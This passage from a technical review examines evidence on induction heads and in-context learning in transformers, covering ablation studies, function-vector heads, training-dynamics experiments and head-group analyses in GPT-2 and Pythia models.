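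The changes on individual tokens also look like induction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Over 75% of the final in-context learning score forms during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues give reasons not to credit induction heads with all of it. They had few snapshots of the large models, so two events could appear simultaneous without being so. The models might also be learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads available for other kinds of composition.

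A further puzzle is that the score ends up at about 0.4 in all these models, from those with two layers to the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by about the same amount in both. Few-shot ability improves greatly with size, so a score that stays the same across sizes can't be a good measure of it.

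### A one-layer model with induction heads

To go beyond coincidences in timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key from one position earlier:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. If s is near 0, the key at "ley" is almost entirely the key that "urs" would have had. A head in the first layer can then match the current "urs" to that key and copy "ley" without a previous-token head.

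If induction heads cause the phase change, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through it. It did, and a two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

This is much better evidence of causation than the timing alone, but it comes from only two modified models and two controls, none with more than two layers. Smearing also helps any other computation that needs the previous token in the key. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the score, but say that bigger models may also use other mechanisms.

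### Removing one head at a time

The study's strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. As in Elhage and colleagues' test of the two-head terms, the experimenters recorded every attention pattern in one run and reused the patterns in a second run, with one head's output set to zero.

Fixing the attention patterns affects which heads appear to contribute to the score. Removing a previous-token head no longer stops the induction heads from finding their matches, so the score falls only when the experimenter removes a head that copies tokens.

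In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score, which can happen even when the model gets worse, because the score is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. Suppose a head stores common word pairs, and removing it raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.3 nats. At token 500 the loss rises only from 2.6 to 2.8, because repetition in the text makes up for some of the damage. The score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although the model predicts worse at both positions.

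The same thing can happen when comparing intact models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model of about 3 billion parameters with a "looped" one that runs a block of layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more between early and late tokens but was still higher than the standard model's at the end of the text.

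The ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP by shifting its usual input, even if the head did nothing important, and a head that matters can appear unimportant if another does the same job. Some exceptions were also unexplained. In a six-layer model with MLPs, for example, one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from the others. The computation needed for these ablations rises faster than the number of parameters, and Olsson and colleagues didn't run them on the full-scale models.

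In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the mechanism itself by replacing attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. Scherlis measured how much of the increase in loss caused by ablating each head this recovered. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one place back recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and including matches on two tokens added another 10 percentage points. Later work using causal scrubbing and path patching similarly found that including longer matches explained more of the head's behaviour, but not all of it.

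### Translation and pattern matching

Olsson and colleagues also looked for induction heads that do more than repeat text, and described three heads in their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model. One copies text literally. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even when the word order differs.

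The third head matches patterns. In its test, each line of text contains either a month or a colour, followed by an animal or a fruit, and then a number for the combination. "June lion" is 0, for example, and "blue cherry" is 3. When the model must predict the number, the head gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. If it spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines, only about a quarter would go to those lines.

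All three heads also match prefixes in random text, with scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. Their copying scores are 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69. The translation head scores only 0.20, and often attends to the right word without directly raising the logit of its translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation.

The translation and pattern-matching heads seem to perform "soft" induction, with similar tokens in place of identical ones. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to many kinds of in-context learning. But the examples are hand-picked, and no experiment showed that the model needs these heads for the tasks. The paper treats the examples only as evidence of plausibility.

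Their overall grades separate the claim that induction heads contribute something from the claim that they account for the majority of in-context learning:

| | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

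For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning depends on the timing of the phase change and on the assumption that large models work like small ones. Rating this evidence "medium" seems a little generous, because the large models had so few snapshots.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova applied the test to few-shot learning in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. They did this by mean ablation, with averages taken over ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

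Most of the tasks ask the model to label short sequences "Foo" or "Bar". In the repetition task, "X H X H" is Foo because it repeats a pair of letters, and a random sequence is Bar. In one of the word tasks, the label depends on whether the pair is a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

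| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Removing about 31 of the 1,024 heads lowers performance on the letter tasks almost to chance, while removing random heads lowers it much less. Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, where removing induction heads left the models with little benefit from the examples in the prompt.

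The word-pair results are less clear. Removing the top 1% of heads lowers performance by only about three percentage points, and removing the next 2% causes the large drop. The cutoff for the top 3% is a prefix-matching score of about 0.3, so some of these heads put most of their attention elsewhere even on repeated random tokens. They may well have another function that matters more for this task.

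Crosbie and Shutova tried to settle this by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Doing this to 3% of heads lowered performance on repetition by 32.6 points, which is 82% of the 39.8-point drop from removing those heads entirely. On word pairs, it lowered performance by 17.2 points, or 57% of the 30.0-point drop from removal. Attention to those positions therefore matters a lot, but the experiment controls only where the heads attend. A head could attend to the right label and write something other than a copy of it.

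### Function-vector heads

A good candidate for what else such heads might write is a function vector, which is a compact representation of the task. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for example, the task is to give a word's opposite. The answer, "small", doesn't appear in the prompt, so no head can produce it by literal copying. Two research groups had found that certain heads write function vectors. Adding one to the model's computation makes the model perform the task even without useful examples.

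Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To calculate a head's function-vector score, they did the following:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for a task, each with ten solved examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
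3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The induction score measured only attention, on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were related, as a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

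They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, they repeated the experiment, this time keeping any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot. This gap grew with the size of the model. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

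In models with more than about 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies reached a different conclusion mainly because of the measure they chose. They propose calling the score "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion with few-shot learning.

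One part of their comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. They selected these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text, so we would expect the function-vector heads to matter more on few-shot tasks. Testing on tasks not used for selection prevents overfitting to particular tasks, but doesn't remove this advantage. Sparing the top function-vector heads also excludes from the induction group some of the heads most likely to matter. This can't explain the whole result, however, because in the seven models where the sets don't overlap, sparing these heads changes nothing when they remove only the top 2%.

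Differences in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In their letter tasks, every possible answer appears in the prompt as a label, so copying from a similar example is a good strategy, but it works much less well for tasks such as antonyms. It would help to know how many of the heads they removed also have high function-vector scores.

### A possible role during training

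Yin and Steinhardt also tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven open Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had first had high induction scores, which then declined, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising for the rest of training.

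Yin and Steinhardt favour the conjecture that induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism. Heads first learn to find and copy a matching example, then learn to extract the task from it. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may always have done both jobs, and their induction scores fell only because their attention became more varied. In that case, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them did considerable damage. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appeared.

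How developers build a model also seems to affect how much its few-shot performance depends on induction heads. In 2026 experiments, Kapl and colleagues compared the standard model with the looped one and with a "grown" model, which starts with few layers and adds more during training by duplicating existing ones. This duplication also copies the strong induction heads that form early. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, and raised the loss on later tokens more. Function-vector heads remained important, but Yin and Steinhardt's result may depend partly on standard training.

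### What survives of the original claim

In small attention-only models, induction heads produce almost all of the fall in loss between early and late tokens, and no later result contradicts this.

The weaker claim about larger models has more support now than in 2022. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations provide causal evidence, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, that induction heads help to lower the loss on later tokens. They don't show that the heads account for most of it, because induction heads could have a larger effect than function-vector heads even if both effects were modest. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the loss difference no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues found clear effects in small models with MLPs. The methods differ in several ways, including whether attention patterns stay fixed, and ablating the top 2%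 of heads in a 48-head model removes only one head.

The claim that induction heads account for in-context learning is weakest for few-shot learning. Induction heads matter on tasks where the answer is a label to copy. But in standard models with more than a billion parameters, induction heads that do not also have a strong function-vector role seem to contribute little to few-shot tasks in general, though they may have been necessary earlier in training.

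The highest-scoring heads don't fully account for how the model copies random sequences, even though this should be the easy case because researchers define induction heads by it. In the ablations in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the five heads identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of the model's gain from repetition.

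## A controlled training experiment: why several induction heads form

Redwood Research's two-layer model had two induction heads, and about 30 heads in Llama-3-8B had prefix-matching scores above roughly 0.3. One head is enough to carry out the induction rule, so it isn't obvious why training produces more. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Their network trains in about seven minutes on a laptop, so they could retrain it many times, each time controlling part of its computation while the rest learned.

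### The task and the model

Each input has five tokens: a picture, its label, a second picture, its label, and then one of the two pictures again. If the input is "A 0 B 1 A", the model should answer 0. The pictures are handwritten characters from the public Omniglot dataset, and a fixed image-recognition network turns them into embeddings. Most experiments use 50 characters and five labels. Singh and colleagues assign the labels at random for each input, so memorising which label belongs to which character doesn't help. The model has to find the earlier copy of the picture and repeat the label that followed it.

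The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It uses rotary position encoding, which rules out pointer arithmetic. The training loss covers only the final answer.

Accuracy first stalls at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so at this stage the model has learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence, but not how to choose the correct one. The loss then drops abruptly, much like the phase change in language models, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The model also does well on characters it never saw in training and on pairs of labels it never saw together.

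Singh and colleagues measure a head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. All eight second-layer heads develop some induction-like behaviour. Head 3 (counting from 0) forms first and remains the strongest.

### Removing one head, and removing all the others

Removing head 3 from the trained model lowers accuracy to about 98%. Removing any one of the other seven second-layer heads makes almost no difference, so by this test alone they would seem to do nothing.

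The opposite test removes every second-layer head except one. The last column of the table shows the results of a further test, described below, which corrects the remaining head's attention.

| Second-layer head left | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 76.5% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| 7 | 58.9% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 62.1% |
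| 0 | 40.3% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 28.5% |

Head 3 is nearly sufficient for the task but hardly necessary, because the other seven heads together also reach about 98% accuracy. Heads 1 and 2 each get about three-quarters of the answers right alone, although removing either from the full model barely lowers accuracy. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on ablations that remove one component at a time.

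They describe the heads as additive. When they switched the heads on one by one, starting with the strongest, the loss fell at every step, and the same happened when they repeated this without head 3. This shows that each head still helps when stronger ones are present, which is a slightly weaker claim than that their contributions add up.

### The task needs only one head

To test whether the redundancy was necessary during training, Singh and colleagues trained the model eight more times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Each of these models learned the task almost perfectly, but somewhat later than the full model did.

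So head 1 can learn to solve the task, even though it scores only 76.5% on its own after being trained with the other heads. Presumably head 3 had removed most of the loss before head 1 finished learning. Singh and colleagues suggest that the network uses its spare heads to learn faster. Faster learning is a benefit of having several heads, but it doesn't explain why they form, because gradient descent doesn't select updates for their effect on later learning speed. A simpler account is that any head that attends slightly more to the correct label reduces the loss, so training strengthens all such heads until little loss remains.

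This resembles a race, and head 3, which learns fastest when trained alone, forms first in the full model. A race explains the order of the other heads less well, since head 1 forms second in the full model but is the third slowest when trained alone. Across five random starting points, heads that learn quickly alone tend to end up stronger, but this correlation is weaker than the one between strength and accuracy.

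### Several sources in the first layer

The first layer is also redundant, since its heads 1, 2 and 5 all act as previous-token heads. Their connections to the second layer are many-to-many. For example, first-layer head 2 can support second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3, and second-layer head 3 can use any of the three previous-token heads. The best single pair reaches 90% accuracy when the experimenters preserve the second layer's values.

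A related experiment contradicts part of the standard explanation. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while restoring either the second layer's attention patterns or its values from a normal run:

| First-layer heads removed | Attention patterns restored | Values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

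As expected, the previous-token heads mainly affect where the second layer attends. But the other five heads strongly affect the values, which the standard explanation derives from the attended token's embedding alone. This contradiction may be less serious than it appears, because in Redwood's model much of the missing effect came from information about the attended token that passed through first-layer heads. The same could be happening here, since these ablations don't show which tokens' information the five heads supply.

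### Clamping: fixing part of the computation during training

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out why induction appears suddenly. They held one part of the computation at its ideal value from the first step of training and watched how the rest developed.

They motivate this with a model that has to learn a product. In the simplest version, the model adjusts three numbers, a, b and c, to minimise ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this quantity is about 0.01, so a barely changes, and the same is true of b and c. The loss plateaus until all three have grown enough to make each other's gradients large, then drops quickly. Fixing b and c at 1 raises the quantity for a to 0.9, about ninety times as large, and a approaches 1 smoothly with no plateau.

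Testing saved snapshots of an ordinary training run would not reveal this. An experimenter could set b and c to 1 in each snapshot to test a alone, but a would still appear to improve suddenly, because b and c delayed its improvement during the run.

Singh and colleagues distinguish three components in the transformer. The first layer passes on the previous token, the induction head matches its query to the right key, and the same head copies the label to the output. They clamped various combinations of these components, with head 3 as the only active head in the second layer.

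| Clamped | Left to learn | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| Passing on the previous token | Matching and copying | Phase change lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | Passing on and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 sequences |
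| Passing on and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Passing on and matching | Copying | Smooth decline with no phase change |

(The paper calls these units iterations, but a standard run of a million sequences has only about 31,000 batches, so they are almost certainly sequences.)

Earlier work concentrated on how the head finds the right token and treated copying as easy. The head does learn to copy smoothly and quickly once it attends correctly, but clamping copying makes everything else form sooner, so copying is, surprisingly, one of the factors in the product.

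The clamp on the first layer is less precise than the clamp on matching, because it also makes the task easier than it would be with a real previous-token head. To clamp matching, the experimenters put all of the head's attention on the correct label. To clamp the first layer, they had the second layer compute its attention from the sequence "A A 0 B A", in which every token except the first and last is replaced by its predecessor, and its values from the original sequence. The head then never has to separate two kinds of information in one residual stream, which may explain some of the reduction to 75,000 sequences. Using the first layer of a trained network is more realistic, but it worked much better when that network had the same starting weights as the one being trained, because different starting weights lead networks to store the information in different directions.

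Clamping also shows what delays induction on harder data. Adding characters slows matching but not copying, while adding labels slows copying but not matching. In the unclamped model, both additions only delay the phase change. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay the formation of induction heads in language models for the same reason that more labels do, but they did not test this.

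Later theory gives a possible order for the three components. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a similar labelling task in a simplified transformer with one head per layer, and proves that copying emerges first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. An untrained head attends to all tokens equally, so its output already contains a little of the correct label, and learning to copy that average reduces the loss immediately. This would explain why Singh and colleagues' model stalls at 50%, with equal weight on both labels. Matching can begin next because even a first layer that attends evenly passes on some of the preceding picture. In a five-token sequence, the first label gives half of its attention to the picture before it, and the second label gives a quarter, which is probably why clamping this attention pattern made little difference.

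The proof also shows that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the number of picture-label pairs, so when there are many pairs, doubling their number makes it take about four times as long. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only three parameters can change, and that the answer always comes from the last pair. The order may not hold in settings that don't meet these assumptions.

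### Judging a head's copying alone

A head can fail because it attends to the wrong label or because it copies the right one badly. To separate these two causes, Singh and colleagues again kept only one second-layer head of the trained model, but forced it to give all its attention to the correct label. Any remaining errors come from how the head copies the label.

With perfect attention, head 3's errors fall from 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences to 58, so about 96% of its mistakes came from attention. Perfect attention raises head 1's accuracy only from 76.5% to 82.8%, which removes about 27% of its errors, and it doesn't improve head 6 at all. All eight heads count as induction-like by where they attend, but several copy poorly.

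Some of this weakness may come from testing the heads one at a time. Training adjusted each head to contribute to a sum, so a head's small contribution toward the right answer may be useful in that sum but too weak to decide the answer alone.

### Do later heads correct earlier ones?

If head 3 forms first and still makes mistakes, the residual loss comes from those mistakes, and later heads might specialise in fixing them. Singh and colleagues call this the "residual heads" hypothesis. They put it in an appendix because the evidence is mixed.

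A direct test uses the 1,553 sequences that head 3 gets wrong on its own. Under the hypothesis, the other heads should do better on these than they do overall, but all seven do worse. Head 2's accuracy falls from 75.1% to 71.7%, and head 6's from 29.2% to 16.6%. Singh and colleagues count this as evidence against the hypothesis. However, the sequences may simply be harder for every head, in which case a head could specialise in head 3's mistakes and still score below its own average on them. A comparison with equally hard sequences that head 3 gets right would be fairer.

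The perfected-attention test provides supporting evidence. Head 3's few copying errors tend to involve labels 1 and 3. Heads 1 and 5, which form later, almost never make mistakes on those labels, as one would expect if they had learned to compensate for head 3.

Singh and colleagues then checked the 58 sequences that head 3 still gets wrong with perfect attention. Head 1, also with perfect attention, scores 86.2% on them, compared with 82.8% overall. The researchers call this inconclusive because no other head does better than its own average on these sequences. The difference is also only two sequences, 50 of the 58 instead of 48. Head 5 gets only 29 right, which is hard to reconcile with its supposed role in correcting head 3.

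Singh and colleagues also trained models with head 3 and one other second-layer head. These learned almost as fast as the full model, but the order in which the partners learned did not match the order in which they form when all eight heads train together. The redundancy of the heads is well established in this model, but whether they also divide the labour is unclear, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they cannot argue convincingly either way.

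### What carries over to language models

The task has only one good solution, and the heads have no other function. In ordinary text, induction is one of many ways to reduce the loss, and a head may have several functions, as Redwood's head 1.5 apparently did. The experiments therefore can't show how many induction heads a language model should have or how long they should take to form. They do show that redundant heads can form without any pressure for redundancy, and that a model can change abruptly without an abrupt cause. The abruptness may depend on the number of heads. On a related synthetic task, *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that a model with one head per layer improved in distinct jumps, while models with several heads improved smoothly.

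There is some evidence that the sudden rise in induction scores in language models has gradual causes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the training examples that most promote induction are spread evenly through training. Influential examples from before or after the rise worked about as well as those from during it when the researchers swapped them in. These results fit a process that builds up steadily until its parts can work together, but don't identify the parts.

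The training data also affects how many induction heads form. *Patterning* (2026) varied the weight of individual tokens in a language model's training. Suppressing the tokens that induction helps predict almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving those tokens more weight produced more heads, and produced them earlier. This is consistent with the idea that heads keep forming as long as they can reduce the loss.

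In the grown models of Kapl and colleagues, most of the strongest final induction heads were copies of early ones, so their redundancy can be explained without a race.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three larger language models, each with about a billion parameters or more, and found that induction appeared early in all of them but that the heads responsible changed considerably afterwards. In one model, OLMoE, the two most selective heads when induction formed gave the induction target 165 and 156 times the attention expected of an unselective head. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1, so ablating heads in the finished model would not reveal that these two had once been the most selective.

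A head can also stay much the same while its role changes. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the labelling task so that each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could then solve the task by induction or by memorising labels. It first learned induction, then gradually switched to a hybrid strategy, picking the label in the sequence that it had memorised for the final picture. The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

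The same study tested whether the second layer's learning had delayed induction. A new model trained on data that only induction could solve made little progress for a long time. When the researchers gave it the second layer and output weights from the model that had switched to the hybrid and kept both fixed, it learned induction quickly.

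## GPT-2 and Pythia: induction spread over many heads

In Singh and colleagues' small model, eight heads shared a task that one head could learn alone. Pretrained language models have hundreds of heads, and removing the heads that most clearly perform induction often leaves some of the copying intact. Wang tested whether a larger group of heads, chosen by how well their weights fit together, accounts for the remaining copying.

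### Finding a group in the weights

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang computed Elhage and colleagues' composition score for every pair of heads in different layers and for all three routes (query, key and value), which gives 28,512 scores. Chance is a poor standard for deciding which scores count as connections, because 47% of the scores are significantly above it. Wang instead compared each score with others for the same route and the same number of layers between the heads, and counted it as a connection only if it was far above the typical score in that group. The threshold was meant to keep false connections to at most 5% of those selected, and 1,051 scores passed.

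Two heads are linked if at least one route between them passes. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to divide networks, then looks for groups with more internal links than expected from the number of links each head has. In GPT-2 small it finds five groups of 19 to 38 heads and leaves out 11 heads that have no link to the main network. Each group spans at least eight of the twelve layers. The result depends partly on random choices, but in ten runs the model's five strongest induction heads always fell in the same group.

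In the run that Wang used for the experiments, this group has 30 heads, including head 4.11 (counting layers and heads from zero), a previous-token head. Of all the earlier heads, it has the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads. The standard explanation predicts this connection, and the method found it without using any information about induction, in a model that has MLPs.

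The weights define the five groups, but Wang needed a behavioural test to identify which group contained the induction heads, and removed only that group.

### The induction gain

To measure copying, Wang gives the model a start marker, 128 random tokens and then the same 128 tokens again. The induction gain is

G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

No model can predict the tokens in the first block. Every token in the second block appeared 128 positions earlier, so a lower loss there must come from using the repetition.

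Intact GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, so its gain is 12.40. A loss of 0.21 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 81%. The loss on the first block is higher than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token the same probability, because the model was trained to predict real text and tends to give random tokens even lower probabilities.

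Wang removes a head by mean ablation, which replaces its output with an average over many positions and prompts. The score is the percentage of the gain that disappears. For comparison, Wang also ablates five random sets of heads, each matching the tested set in the number of heads per layer.

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain removed | Random sets (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
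|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 nats |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 nats |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

The 60.8% figure is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that the model still copies 39% of the tokens. Freezing the five heads raises the loss on the second block to 7.65 nats, which is a geometric mean probability of about 0.05%. By that measure copying has almost stopped. The score is only 60.8% because the loss is logarithmic and the starting point, 12.5 nats, is so bad. The repetition still makes the correct token about 130 times as likely as it would otherwise be, so something in the model is still using it. (An average can't show whether the model copies every token weakly, or a few well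 and the rest not at all.)

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Wang's experiment removes the named heads, which tests whether they are necessary. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads with path patching, which tests whether the named paths are sufficient by keeping only those paths. The two kinds of test can produce completely different results for the same parts of a model.

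To see why, suppose five components each vote for one of two answers, the majority decides the output, and all five vote for the right answer. Ablating a component replaces its vote with a coin toss.

- If the experimenter ablates any one or two components, at least three correct votes remain and the output is always right. No component is necessary, and neither is any pair.
- If the experimenter keeps any three components and ablates the other two, the output is again always right. Every set of three is therefore sufficient.
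- If the experimenter ablates three components, the output is right 87.5% of the time. With four ablated it is right 69% of the time, and with all five 50%.

A researcher who keeps only the first three components and gets a perfect score has shown that they are sufficient, but would be wrong to conclude that the other two do nothing or that these three are special.

A component can just as easily be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose all five voters receive the question from one earlier component. Ablating that component reduces accuracy to 50%. Keeping it and ablating the five voters also gives 50%, because the earlier component can't vote.

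In the standard explanation, several induction heads each contribute to the prediction, and they all rely on previous-token heads for information about which token came before. In the table, freezing head 4.11 alone removes 1.9% of the gain and freezing the other 24 heads removes 13.5%, but freezing all 25 removes 72.9%, far more than the sum. Head 4.11 and the other 24 can apparently stand in for each other. All five induction heads are still working in these tests, so the most likely reason is that several of the 25 frozen heads supply them with the previous-token information.

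Wang thinks the 25 heads contain spare induction mechanisms that single-head tests miss. This may be true, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the previous explanation. When only the five induction heads are frozen, other heads must do the remaining copying. Those heads could be among the 25, or they could be outside the group and depend on previous-token information from it, in which case freezing all 25 would stop their copying too.

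The 13.5% result for the 24 heads on their own is within the range of chance, since one of the five random sets that Wang matched to them removed 36.1% of the gain.

Testing whether the thirty heads are sufficient would require freezing the other 114 and measuring how much of the gain the thirty can produce alone, which Wang did not do. The 94.7% therefore means that very little copying is possible without the thirty heads, but how much they rely on the others remains unknown.

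### What else the group does

A model will fail at almost any task if enough of its heads are removed, so the side effects matter. Freezing the thirty heads, about a fifth of those in GPT-2 small, raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about 60% of what it was. Some increase is expected because induction helps with ordinary text, but freezing the five induction heads alone raises the loss by only 0.09 nats. The group also contains two of the three heads that copy the right name in the sentences about Mary and John from *Interpretability in the Wild*, so it clearly isn't a dedicated induction circuit.

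The random sets are good evidence that removing thirty arbitrary heads from these layers would not stop the copying, but weaker evidence about whether removing any thirty closely connected heads would. The natural control is to freeze each of the other four groups in turn, but Wang left those groups for other work.

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The last two columns show the results for random sets with the same number of heads per layer as the group, and for random sets drawn from anywhere outside the group.

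| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads frozen | Whole group frozen | Random, same layers | Random, outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

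Only GPT-2 medium repeats the original result cleanly. In GPT-Neo, freezing random heads does nearly as much damage as freezing the group, and Wang treats this model as a caveat instead of as evidence. In GPT-2 large, freezing the group adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, so the model is broken in general. (A score above 100% means that the second block has become harder than the first.)

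In Pythia 2.8B the group is so large that half the heads in the same-layer control have to come from the group itself. The other control looks much better, at 2.9%, but its heads come from different layers. Even if the result holds, it narrows induction down only to 43% of the heads.

The intact Pythia 160M has a loss of 24.55 nats on the first block and 7.33 on the repeated one. Its gain is larger than GPT-2 small's, mostly because it predicts the first block so badly. It gives the repeated tokens a geometric mean probability of only 0.07%, about the same as GPT-2 small without its five induction heads.

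Freezing the five induction heads removes less than 5% of the gain in GPT-2 medium and large. The figure is small partly because of the logarithm again, since the probability of the correct token in GPT-2 medium still falls from about 82% to 54%. But unlike GPT-2 small, these larger models clearly still copy, so they must have other heads that can do most of the copying.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, found a difference in the same direction with another method. They followed the strongest attention links backwards from the answer position and cut the 60 to 70 links they found. This lowered the correct token's logit by an average of 4.42 in GPT-2 small and 1.51 in GPT-2 medium. Cutting random links had almost no effect in either model, but Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this is a weak control because random links carry far less attention.

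MLPs also contribute. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly their output weights match the inputs of the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed under 1% of the gain, but freezing the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. The standard explanation, which comes from models without MLPs, does not account for this contribution.

### Deleting two dimensions

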